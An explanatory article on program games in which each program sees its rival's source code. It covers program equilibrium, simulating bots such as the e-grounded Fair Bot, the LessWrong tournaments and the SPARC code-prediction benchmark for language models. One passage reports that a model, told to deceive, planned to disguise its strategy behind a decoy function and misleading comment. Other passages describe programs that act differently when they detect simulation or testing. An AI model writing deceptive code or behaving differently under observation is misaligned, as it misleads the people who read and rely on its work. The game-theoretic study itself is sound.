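# Reading, Running, Fuzzing and Symbolically Analysing an Opponent's Program

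## Program games and the problem of predicting an opponent's code

In a program game, players submit computer programs that choose their moves, and each program receives the other's source code as input. The idea dates from the 1980s. For most of its history, economists and computer scientists studied it in theory, as a model of commitments that others can inspect and of software that acts for an owner. Large language models have made these games playable in practice because they can write the programs. A model then has to work out from the rival program's source code what that program will do against the model's own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models play these games against each other in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, and they treat this kind of prediction as a prerequisite for playing.

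The underlying game is nearly always the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, and the pair of choices fixes what each of them gets (row player's payoff first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Game theorists call the 5 the temptation to defect, the 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, the 1 the punishment for mutual defection and the 0 the sucker's payoff, which a player gets for cooperating with a defector. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use these four values, as did the organisers of two competitions in 2004 and 2005. Slany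 and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes those competitions from the entrants' side.

### Program equilibrium and the copy-only cooperator

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the program game its standard form. He started from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare with other files. Each player submits a program, a computer runs them all, and each program outputs a move or a probability for each move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by replacing only its own. This is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves.

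His example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a copy-only cooperator, which compares the two source texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they differ. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are less than 3, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it yields cooperation in a one-round game. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the same program back to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The program needs its own text for the comparison. Most authors give it access, and where they do not, a programmer can write it as a quine, a program that reproduces its own source.

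Cooperation is one of many equilibria. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any pair of fixed moves that is an equilibrium of the underlying game is also an equilibrium of the program game, since a player can always submit a program that ignores its input. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium too. Tennenholtz's general theorem implies that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, any pair of average payoffs that the players can produce by choosing independently is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided neither player gets less than 1. A player can secure at least 1 by defecting, and the other player can hold it to 1 by defecting as well. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other does so half the time, they average 1.5 and 4. The players can keep these payoffs in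 equilibrium by submitting identical programs that assign the two roles and defect if the programs' texts differ.

All of this relies on comparing program text, which is a poor guide to behaviour. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that if two communities write slightly different programs that each cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, those programs will defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an agent in C++ and an agent in Python that defect against each other because both depend on program equality. Researchers have since proposed programs that simulate each other or search for proofs about each other, so that they respond to a rival's behaviour rather than its text.

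Unlike the copy-only cooperator, such programs need to predict what the rival will do, and so do their designers. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue that designers can hardly be in equilibrium with one another if they cannot foresee the outcome of even one game between fully specified programs. On that view, prediction is a prerequisite for equilibrium, and it deserves study whether or not anyone's choice of program is optimal.

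### One-shot and iterated games

In a one-shot game, the rival's program receives the source code of the program it plays against and returns a single move. The player analysing it ultimately needs to predict its move on only one input, the exact text that the player will submit, including comments and blank lines, because the rival's code may react to any of it. If a model predicts the rival's move and then tidies its own program, it has changed the input and strictly must predict again.

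In an iterated game the two programs play many rounds, and the rival's input includes the history of past moves as well as the source code. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this setting, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move, so it uses the history and ignores the source. Iterated play also requires that two rewards exceed one temptation plus one sucker's payoff. Here 6 exceeds 5, so steady cooperation scores higher than taking turns at exploiting each other.

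If a rival ignores source code and uses no randomness, the number of possible histories doubles with each round. The rival's past moves follow from its code and the other player's moves, so only the other player's moves can vary freely, and there are 2 to the power *k* − 1 possible histories before round *k*. Over the ten rounds that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023, and a computer can try every one. In a game of 200 rounds, the average that Slany and Kienreich assume in their calculations, there are 2¹⁹⁹ possible histories before the last round alone, about 8 × 10⁵⁹. If the rival also reads source code, its inputs can also include any source text.

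### Analysis before submission and analysis during play

A language model can analyse a rival's program before it submits its own. It may have a Python interpreter, a solver and plenty of time, and it can change its program in response to what it finds. But even a correct analysis can be out of date if the rival also changes its program. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, a match has ten meta-rounds. In each, both models write a program, and the two programs then play the base game for ten rounds. Before writing, a model can inspect the rival's program from the previous meta-round and the history of play, but not the program the rival is writing for the coming one.

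The submitted program can also analyse its rival during play. It receives the rival's actual source, so it never works from an outdated version, but it is limited to the running time the game allows and the method its author built in. The models in those experiments wrote programs that parse the rival's code and choose moves based on the result. A short parser like this analyses code much more crudely than the model that wrote it, so a model's score on a code-reading benchmark is weak evidence of what its submitted program can detect.

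A player can use both. A model can write its conclusion about the opponent's code into its own program, along with a check that the code hasn't changed and a quick test or cautious default to use if it has.

### Ways of finding out what a program does

Whoever does the analysis, model or program, has these methods to choose from:

- Reading is working out the program's behaviour from its text without executing it; where the goal is the result on one particular input, the usual name is output prediction.
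- Running is executing the program on an input of interest, above all one's own source code, and noting the move that comes back.
- Fuzzing is running the program on many automatically generated inputs and looking for a stated kind of behaviour, such as a defection against a player who has always cooperated.
- Symbolic execution is running the program on unknowns instead of values and collecting the condition under which it takes each path, so that a solver (software that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, or shows that none exist) can produce an input for a given path.
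- Comparison with a reference strategy is giving the same inputs to the rival and to a program whose cooperative behaviour is already known, tit-for-tat for instance, and looking for a difference in their moves.

Reading and symbolic execution need the opponent's code, while running and fuzzing need only a system that responds to inputs. This difference matters outside the pure program game because, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, players in most practical settings have partial access to one another, as when a player can query a deployed model without seeing its weights.

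No method can correctly predict the behaviour of every program. For any program M, one can write a rival that runs M and then cooperates. This rival cooperates exactly if M finishes, so an analyser that always predicted such rivals correctly would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to any property of the function a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others do not. As *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) puts it in terms of source code, no program can tell from the source alone which are which. A time limit removes the obstacle in principle. Suppose the game stops every program after a fixed number of steps and counts an unfinished program as defecting. Running the rival up to the limit then yields its move on any one input. The rival can read only so many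 characters within the limit, so only finitely many inputs can make a difference, and trying them all would settle any question about its behaviour. In practice there are far too many to try, since there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 bytes, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but many individual programs are easy to predict, such as one that always defects. Comparing the texts of two programs is also still possible, so the copy-only cooperator can always reach a decision. But the limit does affect questions that players care about. Slany and Kienreich entered teams of strategies in which some members sacrificed themselves to raise another member's score. They proved that no general procedure can tell from the source code of two strategies whether, after some opening moves, one will keep defecting while the other keeps cooperating. Cooper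 and colleagues faced the same limit when they wanted their program to disregard any simulated move that depends on the rival's private random numbers. No program can decide that dependence in general, so theirs checks whether the rival's code reads those numbers during the run. This check always gives an answer, but it sometimes rejects a harmless program that reads a random number and doesn't use it.

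Theorists have dealt with programs that might never halt in several ways. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs in which every pairing finishes, and Oesterheld suggests a default move, such as defection, for a program that does not finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) lets players submit any program, but each step multiplies the player's payoff by a number slightly below one, and a program that never halts earns nothing. Fortnow suggests thinking of this number as about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that rate, a billion steps of analysis reduce the payoff by about 0.1%, and a trillion steps reduce it by about 63%. Real contests are closer to a deadline with a default move, which is simple to enforce.

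### The hash program

A program can finish at once and still be hard to predict. The following one-shot program takes the form that Critch and colleagues use for their agents, a Python function that receives the opponent's source as a string and returns C or D:

```python
import hashlib

def hash_program(opp_source):
    digest = hashlib.sha256(opp_source.encode()).hexdigest()
    return "D" if digest.startswith("00") else "C"
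```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns a text of any length into a digest of 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. Two hexadecimal digits have 16 × 16 = 256 possible values, so about 1 source text in 256 has a digest beginning with "00". The hash program defects against opponents with those source texts and cooperates with all others. If the opponent's source were "abc", the digest would begin with "ba", and the hash program would cooperate.

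The program is a poor strategy. Its move doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so an opponent that always defects gets 5 in about 255 cases out of 256, an average of 4.98, while one that always cooperates averages 2.99. The program is useful as a test case for the methods above. A competent programmer or model can read the function and state its rule and defection rate exactly, but they can't tell just by reading it which move it will make against a particular opponent. That requires the SHA-256 digest of the opponent's source, which takes 64 rounds of arithmetic per block of text to compute.

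## The case for running the opponent's program on one's own source

In a one-shot game, the rival's program will receive only one input, the source text that the player submits. The player can therefore run the rival's program on that text before the game and see which move it returns. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same move, a single run shows what it will do, and the player doesn't have to understand how it works. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) count this among the ways in which games with AI agents could differ from games between people, because others who know an agent's source code may be able to simulate it and so predict its behaviour accurately.

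A run also gives stronger evidence than an interpretation of the code. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of the simulated program's behaviour, since the run goes through every step from the input to the move. Simulation also works on programs that nobody can interpret. Cooper and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer it to formal proof, since it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but anyone who has the network can run it.

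### Conditions for an exact prediction

The prediction is certain only if all of the following hold:

- The rival is deterministic. Oesterheld's 2022 note treats a randomising program as a deterministic one with an extra input, an endless string of random bits. The player can't know which bits the rival will receive in the game, and so lacks part of the input.
- The input is the same, down to the last space. A referee who strips out comments, or wraps each entry in extra code before passing it on, changes it.
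- The environment is the same. A program can consult the clock, the version of the language or the chain of functions that called it, and some programs use such clues to recognise a test.
- The run finishes within the game's time limit. A rival that needs nine of its ten seconds on the player's machine may miss the deadline on a slower one and receive the default move.
- The rival's code is final.

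Players often can't meet the last condition, since everyone in the standard program game submits at the same time. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, a model can run only the program its opponent submitted in the previous meta-round, which gives the opponent's upcoming move only if the code hasn't changed. The submitted program receives the opponent's final code and can run that instead.

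The argument also applies to iterated games. If both programs are deterministic, only one history can arise, so running the whole match in advance reproduces every move of the real one. A ten-round match passes through ten of the 1,023 possible histories, and a player who has run it in advance knows the rival's moves in all ten without examining the other 1,013.

### From one predicted move to a reply

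A player can learn from reading the hash program that it defects about 1 time in 256, and can learn its actual move by running it once on the player's own source. If the player then adds a single space to that source, the chance of defection is again about 1 in 256, whatever the program did before, and the player has to run it again to find out its move.

An exploiter who plans to submit a constant defector can use this sensitivity by running the hash program on it, adding a space if the answer is D, and repeating until the answer is C. That guarantees 5 points instead of an average of 4.98. The gain is tiny only because the hash program defects so rarely. If it defected whenever the digest began with one of the digits 8 to f, which happens for half of all texts, a constant defector would average 3 points without any runs and would get 5 after trying two versions on average.

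So a run answers the question "what will this rival do against this text?", whereas a player choosing a program needs to know how the rival's move changes with the text. The player has to run the rival on every program it might submit, work out its own move in each case, and compare the payoffs. Here are the player's payoffs for three programs against three simple rivals:

| Rival's program | Player always defects | Player always cooperates | Player submits a copy of the rival |
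|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy-only cooperator | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A player who plans to defect and runs each rival once on that plan sees D from both the constant defector and the copy-only cooperator, so defecting looks like the right reply to both. Against the copy-only cooperator, defecting earns 1 point, while submitting a copy of the rival would have earned 3. Running the rival on more programs helps only if one of them happens to be the copy. The outputs give the player no reason to try a copy, so the idea has to come from reading the rival's text.

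### Rivals that randomise

Each run of a randomising rival is one sample of its behaviour. Suppose the rival defects with probability 0.8 whatever it reads. A player who runs it once and copies the result will cooperate 1 time in 5, but the rival draws its real move independently, so 4 out of 5 of those cooperations meet a defection. This player averages 1.56 against the rival, while one who always defects averages 1.8.

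The estimate improves slowly with more runs. Ten runs of this program have an 11% chance of producing only defections, which would make it look like a constant defector, and twenty runs have a 1% chance. A hundred runs give its cooperation rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Comparing candidates takes more runs. To distinguish a 20% cooperation rate against one program from a 30% rate against another, a player needs about 300 runs on each, by the usual statistical standards. The estimates are still useful because the player's average payoff depends on the rival only through these rates.

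### Programs that run each other

So far the player has done the running before submission. A submitted program can also run the opponent during play, with its own source as the input, and copy the move the opponent returns. It cooperates against a constant cooperator and defects against a constant defector. It never finishes against another program of the same kind, because each has to run the other to find out what to copy, and they keep starting new runs until the time limit. A counter inside the program wouldn't help, since each new run starts from the same source text with the counter at zero.

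The solution in Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, is to break the chain at random. His program cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise runs its opponent on itself and copies the result. Later papers call it the e-grounded Fair Bot. In Python it's short:

```python
import random

def grounded_fair_bot(opp_source):
    if random.random() < E:
        return "C"
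    return run(opp_source, MY_SOURCE)
```

Here `run` stands for whatever facility the game provides for executing a program on an input, and `MY_SOURCE` for the program's own text.

Suppose both players submit this program. Each run ends immediately with probability e and otherwise starts another run, forming a chain. A chain has exactly *n* runs with probability (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ × e, and its average length is 1/e. With e = 0.1, the average is ten runs per chain, and about 1 chain in 200 has more than 50. Each player's program starts a chain, so a match takes twenty runs on average. The last program in every chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* nevertheless lists potentially long run times as a weakness of the approach.

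Oesterheld compares the e-grounded Fair Bot to tit-for-tat. It cooperates at the bottom of the chain, which corresponds to the first round, and further up it copies the opponent's move from the run below. Because it responds to moves, it avoids the copy-only cooperator's sensitivity to wording. Two e-grounded Fair Bots cooperate even if their wording and values of e differ. They don't cooperate with a copy-only cooperator, which defects against both. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld concedes that "robust" is an intuitive notion here. Theorists have not turned it into a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium.

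### How large e can be

A larger e shortens the chains but lets defectors earn more. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if no other program earns more than 3 against the e-grounded Fair Bot.

A constant defector gets 5 when the Fair Bot cooperates outright, which happens with probability e, and 1 when the Fair Bot runs the defector's program and copies its move. The defector's average payoff is 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e, which is at most 3 if e is at most 1/2.

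A rival can do better by randomising. Suppose it cooperates with probability *q* each time it runs. The Fair Bot then cooperates with probability *p* = e + (1 − e)*q*. The rival's real move and the move the Fair Bot copies come from separate runs with independent draws, so the rival can happen to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. Its average payoff is

3*qp* + 5(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)*q* − (1 − e)*q*².

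At *q* = 1 this equals 3, the payoff from cooperating. The curve bends downwards, and its slope at *q* = 1 is (3 − 5e) − 2(1 − e) = 1 − 3e. If e is at most 1/3, the payoff rises all the way to *q* = 1 and the rival does best by always cooperating. If e is larger, the rival gains by sometimes defecting. Allowing rivals that randomise therefore lowers the bound on e from 1/2 to 1/3.

| e | Average runs in a chain | Fair Bot's payoff against a constant defector | Constant defector's payoff | Best payoff for any rival |
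|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 3.02 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 3.125 |

Oesterheld's 2022 note, citing his original paper, gives a different bound: the programs are in equilibrium if both values of e are at most 2/3 and at least one is above zero. The note uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, with a temptation of 4 instead of 5, and the same derivation reproduces its figure. A constant defector gets 1 + 3e, which is at most 3 if e is at most 2/3. A randomiser gets 1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)*q*, which rises with *q* under the same condition, so randomising brings no further advantage. Defecting gains 1 point against either move when the temptation is 4, but 2 points against a cooperator when it is 5, and a randomiser collects that larger gain whenever the simulation happened to show cooperation.

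For any Prisoner's Dilemma with temptation T, reward R, punishment P and sucker's payoff S, e must not exceed the smaller of (R − P)/(T − P) and 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). A program that copies the 2/3 from the note into a game with the usual payoffs would be open to exploitation. This all assumes that the rival can't distinguish a simulated run from the real one. A rival that can will cooperate in the simulation, defect in the game and get 5 at any value of e.

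### Which outcomes simulating programs can sustain

Oesterheld's paper generalises the idea to other two-player games. A program can take any repeated-game strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, and respond instead to the move the opponent's program makes in a simulated run. Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can sustain a much wider range of payoffs, and Cooper and colleagues asked how much of that range simulation can recover.

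The original program has a problem with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, every simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. At e = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow without end. Simulating only one randomly chosen player keeps the chain finite but may not reveal whom to punish. In one of the paper's examples, players 2 and 3 each get 6 if everyone cooperates. Either of them gets 11 by defecting alone, but only 5 if the other two both punish. Player 1 has to choose which of them to punish. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may be cheating, or may be punishing a defection it saw when it simulated player 3.

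The new program uses a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e, and treats that count, T, as the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game. If T is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates each earlier round by running all the programs, including itself, on the sequence with the first few numbers removed, and then responds to the resulting history. The nested runs have ever smaller counts, so they end with probability 1. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own, so it can't conclude that it is in a simulation.

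Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared randomness, simulation-based programs can sustain any payoffs the players can jointly produce, provided each player gets strictly more than the payoff the others can hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means more than 1 each. Without shared randomness, a second version of the program sustains outcomes that Oesterheld's original cannot, even with two players. However, they prove that no simulation-based program can then reproduce Tennenholtz's theorem in full, and they leave open exactly which outcomes are achievable. For games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, they prove a general result without shared randomness. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 is such a game, since a player adds 1 to its own score by defecting or 3 to the other's by cooperating. The version with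 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not, because 5 + 0 differs from 3 + 1. The e-grounded Fair Bot alone can sustain mutual cooperation in both versions. The theorems cover only programs that halt against each other, and they assume that checking a random number against e takes no time.

### The LessWrong tournaments

Programmers tried these ideas against each other before most of the theory existed. In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with visible source code on the forum LessWrong. The 21 entries were Scheme functions, and each played one round against every other. Entries could run their opponents with Scheme's built-in `eval`. The sample entry in the announcement ran its opponent on a program that always cooperates and copied the answer. A program that exceeded the ten-second limit got the payoff of a cooperator, while its opponent got the payoff due against a defector, so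 stalling never beat defecting.

Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, reported that the three highest scorers all ignored their opponents' code and played at random. The winner, which defected about 80% of the time, scored 39, and the other two, which tossed a fair coin, scored 38 and 36. Luck had a large part in this. Three entries that always cooperated behaved identically and still scored 24, 26 and 28, and the gap between first and fourth place was only 5 points. One reader then reran the whole tournament 100 times:

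| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with the three constant cooperators; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Ran and copied the opponent, subject to an extra check; in practice defected every time | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Random, about 80% defection | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran the opponent under a timer | 34 | 34.37 |
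| So8res | Ran the opponent under a timer | 33 | 32.93 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| nshepperd | Ran the opponent in a rebuilt environment, and often crashed | 25 | 26.55 |
| HonoreDB | Ran the opponent twice on a disguised defector, then decided whether to copy it | 23 | 26.43 |

The two programs that did best on average did almost nothing but defect. Quinn's delay was aimed at simulators. A program that ran Quinn's entry twice would exceed ten seconds and lose a point, while Quinn would lose nothing. This makes sense only if the aim is to outrank other entrants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses this problem with how tournaments reward players, and Mennen's contest is one of its examples. Another entrant checked the programs that had cooperated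 with selbram's entry and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain defector. One of those two cooperated because it found the word "quine" in selbram's code. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls many of the programs as simple checks for particular words, and he thinks the resulting play had little to do with the strategic situation.

The simulators' problems closely match the conditions above. Four of the 21 entries randomised, so a program that ran one of them once and trusted the result was relying on a single sample. nshepperd's entry crashed because its simulated environment differed from the real one. The real `eval` uses the standard library when a program doesn't specify a set of definitions, but nshepperd's imitation didn't, so the entry crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that called `eval` in this ordinary way. BloodyShrimp exploited a difference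 in input. Some contestants avoided endless mutual simulation by using a series of ranked copies, each of which ran the opponent on a copy of lower rank. The opponent therefore read a slightly different text in the simulation than in the game, and BloodyShrimp's program defected if it noticed a change in length.

Several simulators cooperated with the three constant cooperators, giving up the points they would have gained by defecting. One entrant explained that he did this deliberately, because others might run his program on a constant cooperator, as the sample entry did, and defect if it exploited the cooperator. With so few sophisticated rivals in the field, the precaution lost more points than it gained. Overall, the tournament is poor evidence against running rival code. It shows that in a field with many random or careless programs, defecting does well and a single run is easy to misread.

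A year later tetronian2, another forum member, organised a version in which the programs, now in Haskell, could run each other but couldn't read each other's source. The penalty for running out of time was smaller, and each match had 100 rounds. Eleven programs entered, and tetronian2 ran the elimination tournament 1,000 times. The four best programs all simulated their opponents, and three of them, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, shared first place in 963 of the runs.

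These three ran the opponent on more than one possible future, as the argument about choosing a reply recommends. CheeseBot simulated the following rounds with a history in which it had just defected, and cooperated if the opponent would punish it. DavidMonRoBot compared the results of cooperating and defecting against opponents that didn't simulate, and played tit-for-tat against those that did. It kept its simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that programs simulating it would not run out of time. Since each found that the others would retaliate, they cooperated with one another throughout.

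Simulation did not guarantee a good score, and a program could score well without it. Pip, a simulator of almost 500 lines, never survived the first stage and defected even against itself. SimHatingTitForTat, which did not run its opponent's program and punished any departure from tit-for-tat, had the second-highest average score in that stage, although it never reached a final. This suggests that in a long match a simple retaliator gets most of the benefit of simulation, because the other player's past moves reveal much of its behaviour. A one-shot game has no past moves to learn from, but tight limits can make simulation impractical there too. Filan took part in a later one-shot tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, which required short JavaScript programs and disqualified any that ran too long. A few entrants managed to write sophisticated programs within those limits, and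 for the rest, he recalls, a crude check of the opponent's text was better than nothing.

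## The case for reading the code without running it

The keyword checks in those tournaments are a primitive kind of reading. A language model can follow the control flow of the same code, work out what each condition depends on and describe the whole strategy in a sentence or two, without executing anything.

### Advantages over running

A run follows a single path through a program, while the code contains every path. In Mennen's tournament, one entry cooperated with selbram's because selbram's code contained the word "quine". Someone who only ran that entry on drafts without the word would not learn that the word mattered, but a player who read the entry would find the condition immediately and could add the word.

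Reading a program's code also shows why it makes its moves, so the reader can predict what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give an example from the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid. A player earns 1 point for any coin it collects and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. Kimi K2, the model that writes the programs in these experiments, read its rival's last program and concluded that it was deterministic, ignored the history of play and walked towards one of the two coins by a fixed rule. It then wrote a program that predicts the rival's next step on any board and picks the best reply. A few runs would have shown the rival's moves on only a few boards.

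However, the model's program mistakenly passes the two coins to the rival's rule in its own order instead of the rival's, so it predicts the rival's move as if the colours were swapped. Comparing a few predictions with the rival's actual moves would have exposed the mistake.

Reading a program is also safer than running it. A program that nobody executes can't delete files, use up memory or behave well because it has recognised a test. A player who runs a rival's code needs an isolated environment, and a model without an interpreter can't run it at all.

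Finally, running the opponent's program requires an input, and a player who hasn't written a program yet doesn't have one. That player can still read the code and recognise, for example, a program that cooperates only with copies of itself.

The main risk is that the rival's author wrote the code to mislead readers. The experimenters told the Coin Game model to deceive its opponent wherever that would help, and it planned to hide its look-ahead behind a decoy function and a comment describing a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program has neither, but a more careful deceiver would have included both. A reader therefore has to rely on the code's logic, not its names and comments.

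### The SPARC benchmark

The most direct test of whether models can do this is SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. It consists of 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a Python library for research on the game. The programs range from 23 to 278 lines and average 76. Of these, 154 are deterministic and 85 use randomness.

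For each strategy, a model receives the source code and must predict whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In one condition the model may reply only "yes" or "no", and in the other it reasons step by step before answering. The reasoning models, which already work through a problem before replying, were tested only in the first condition.

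Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the test on two altered versions of the code, to find out how much the models relied on labels such as "TitForTat". In the masked version they removed all comments and replaced the class names with generic ones. In the scrambled version they also replaced the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings, and told the models that the names meant nothing. The logic stayed the same throughout. These are the percentages of correct answers:

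| Model | Answer only, original | Answer only, masked | Answer only, scrambled | Reasoning first, original | Reasoning first, masked | Reasoning first, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4 | 58.1 | 43.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8 | 59.3 | 51.9 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 68.5 | 66.4 | 49.8 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 75.9 |
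| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60.2 | 63.5 | 60.6 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.6 | 73.0 | 77.6 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 | – | – | – |
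| o4-mini (reasoning) | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 | – | – | – |

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, misjudged about 30 of the 239 strategies in their original form, 29 with class names masked and 38 with all names scrambled. So it depended only a little on names.

Reasoning before answering mattered far more, and it helped every model tested both ways. With reasoning, Mistral Small's errors on the original code fell from about 143 to 49. Without it, the model scored well below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it heavily favoured one of the two answers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's overview of the dataset doesn't include the number of strategies that count as cooperative, so it's hard to tell how well a model would do by giving the same answer every time.

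Scrambling the code doesn't completely rule out memory, because Axelrod is a public library and a model may recognise a well-known algorithm by its structure even with every name changed. The renaming tool also left traces of the original strategy name in about 2% of the programs, or roughly five.

### Comparing SPARC's readers with a ten-round run

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner produced SPARC's answer key by running each strategy against an unconditional cooperator for ten rounds and labelling it cooperative if it cooperated every time. An agent that ran the same ten rounds would match the key on all 154 deterministic strategies without understanding any of them, so an agent that only read the code could at best equal its score on these strategies.

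Models were significantly less accurate on the 85 strategies that use randomness than on the deterministic ones, but part of that shortfall is unavoidable. Suppose a strategy defects with a probability of 5% in each round. It gets through ten rounds without defecting in about 60% of matches, so if the key records one match, a model that reads the code perfectly and answers "yes" will be right only 60% of the time. An agent that runs the strategy once and copies the result will agree with the key only if both matches go the same way, which happens 52% of the time. Reading has an advantage here, since the probability is often written in the code.

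SPARC thus tests how well reading a program can substitute for running it, much like output-prediction benchmarks for general code. It shows that a model without an interpreter can recover most of what a short run would reveal. It does not measure the advantages of reading over running, such as finding a branch that a run would miss or judging a program before the input is known. For example, a strategy that first defects in round eleven counts as cooperative.

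Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent can decide to reciprocate if it can reliably infer that an opponent's code is conditionally cooperative, but the benchmark also gives limited support to this use. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates get the same label, because neither defects against an unconditional cooperator. Yet in a long match, steady cooperation earns the most against tit-for-tat, apart from a possible defection in the last round, while constant defection earns the most against the unconditional cooperator. To choose between these replies, a player has to know how the rival responds to a defection, which the benchmark doesn't test.

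### Models as approximate interpreters

A language model can infer what a program is meant to do and act on that, whereas an ordinary interpreter executes the program exactly. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call such a model an approximate interpreter and credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with the idea. In reinforcement learning, agents usually learn their strategies as neural networks. One agent can't make much use of another's network, because it may have millions of parameters and very different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. Source code is shorter and language models can read it, so Lin and colleagues have the agents' strategies written as programs.

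In this method, two agents take turns writing programs. On each turn, the model receives the other agent's source code and writes a program in reply. The system runs this program in a sandbox to find errors, plays it against the other agent's program for several episodes, and gives the model the errors, moves and rewards so that it can revise its reply. After a number of turns, the system keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined reward. The finished programs don't read each other's code during play.

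Lin and colleagues tried this with o4-mini on three games in which each player chooses one of three actions and both receive the same payoff. In the Climbing Game, for example, each gets 11 if both choose the first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. An agent that can read its partner's program can safely choose the first action when its partner does. The agents immediately settled on the best outcomes of the Climbing Game and a simpler coordination game, with combined payoffs of 22 and 6, and found the best outcome of the third game after one revision.

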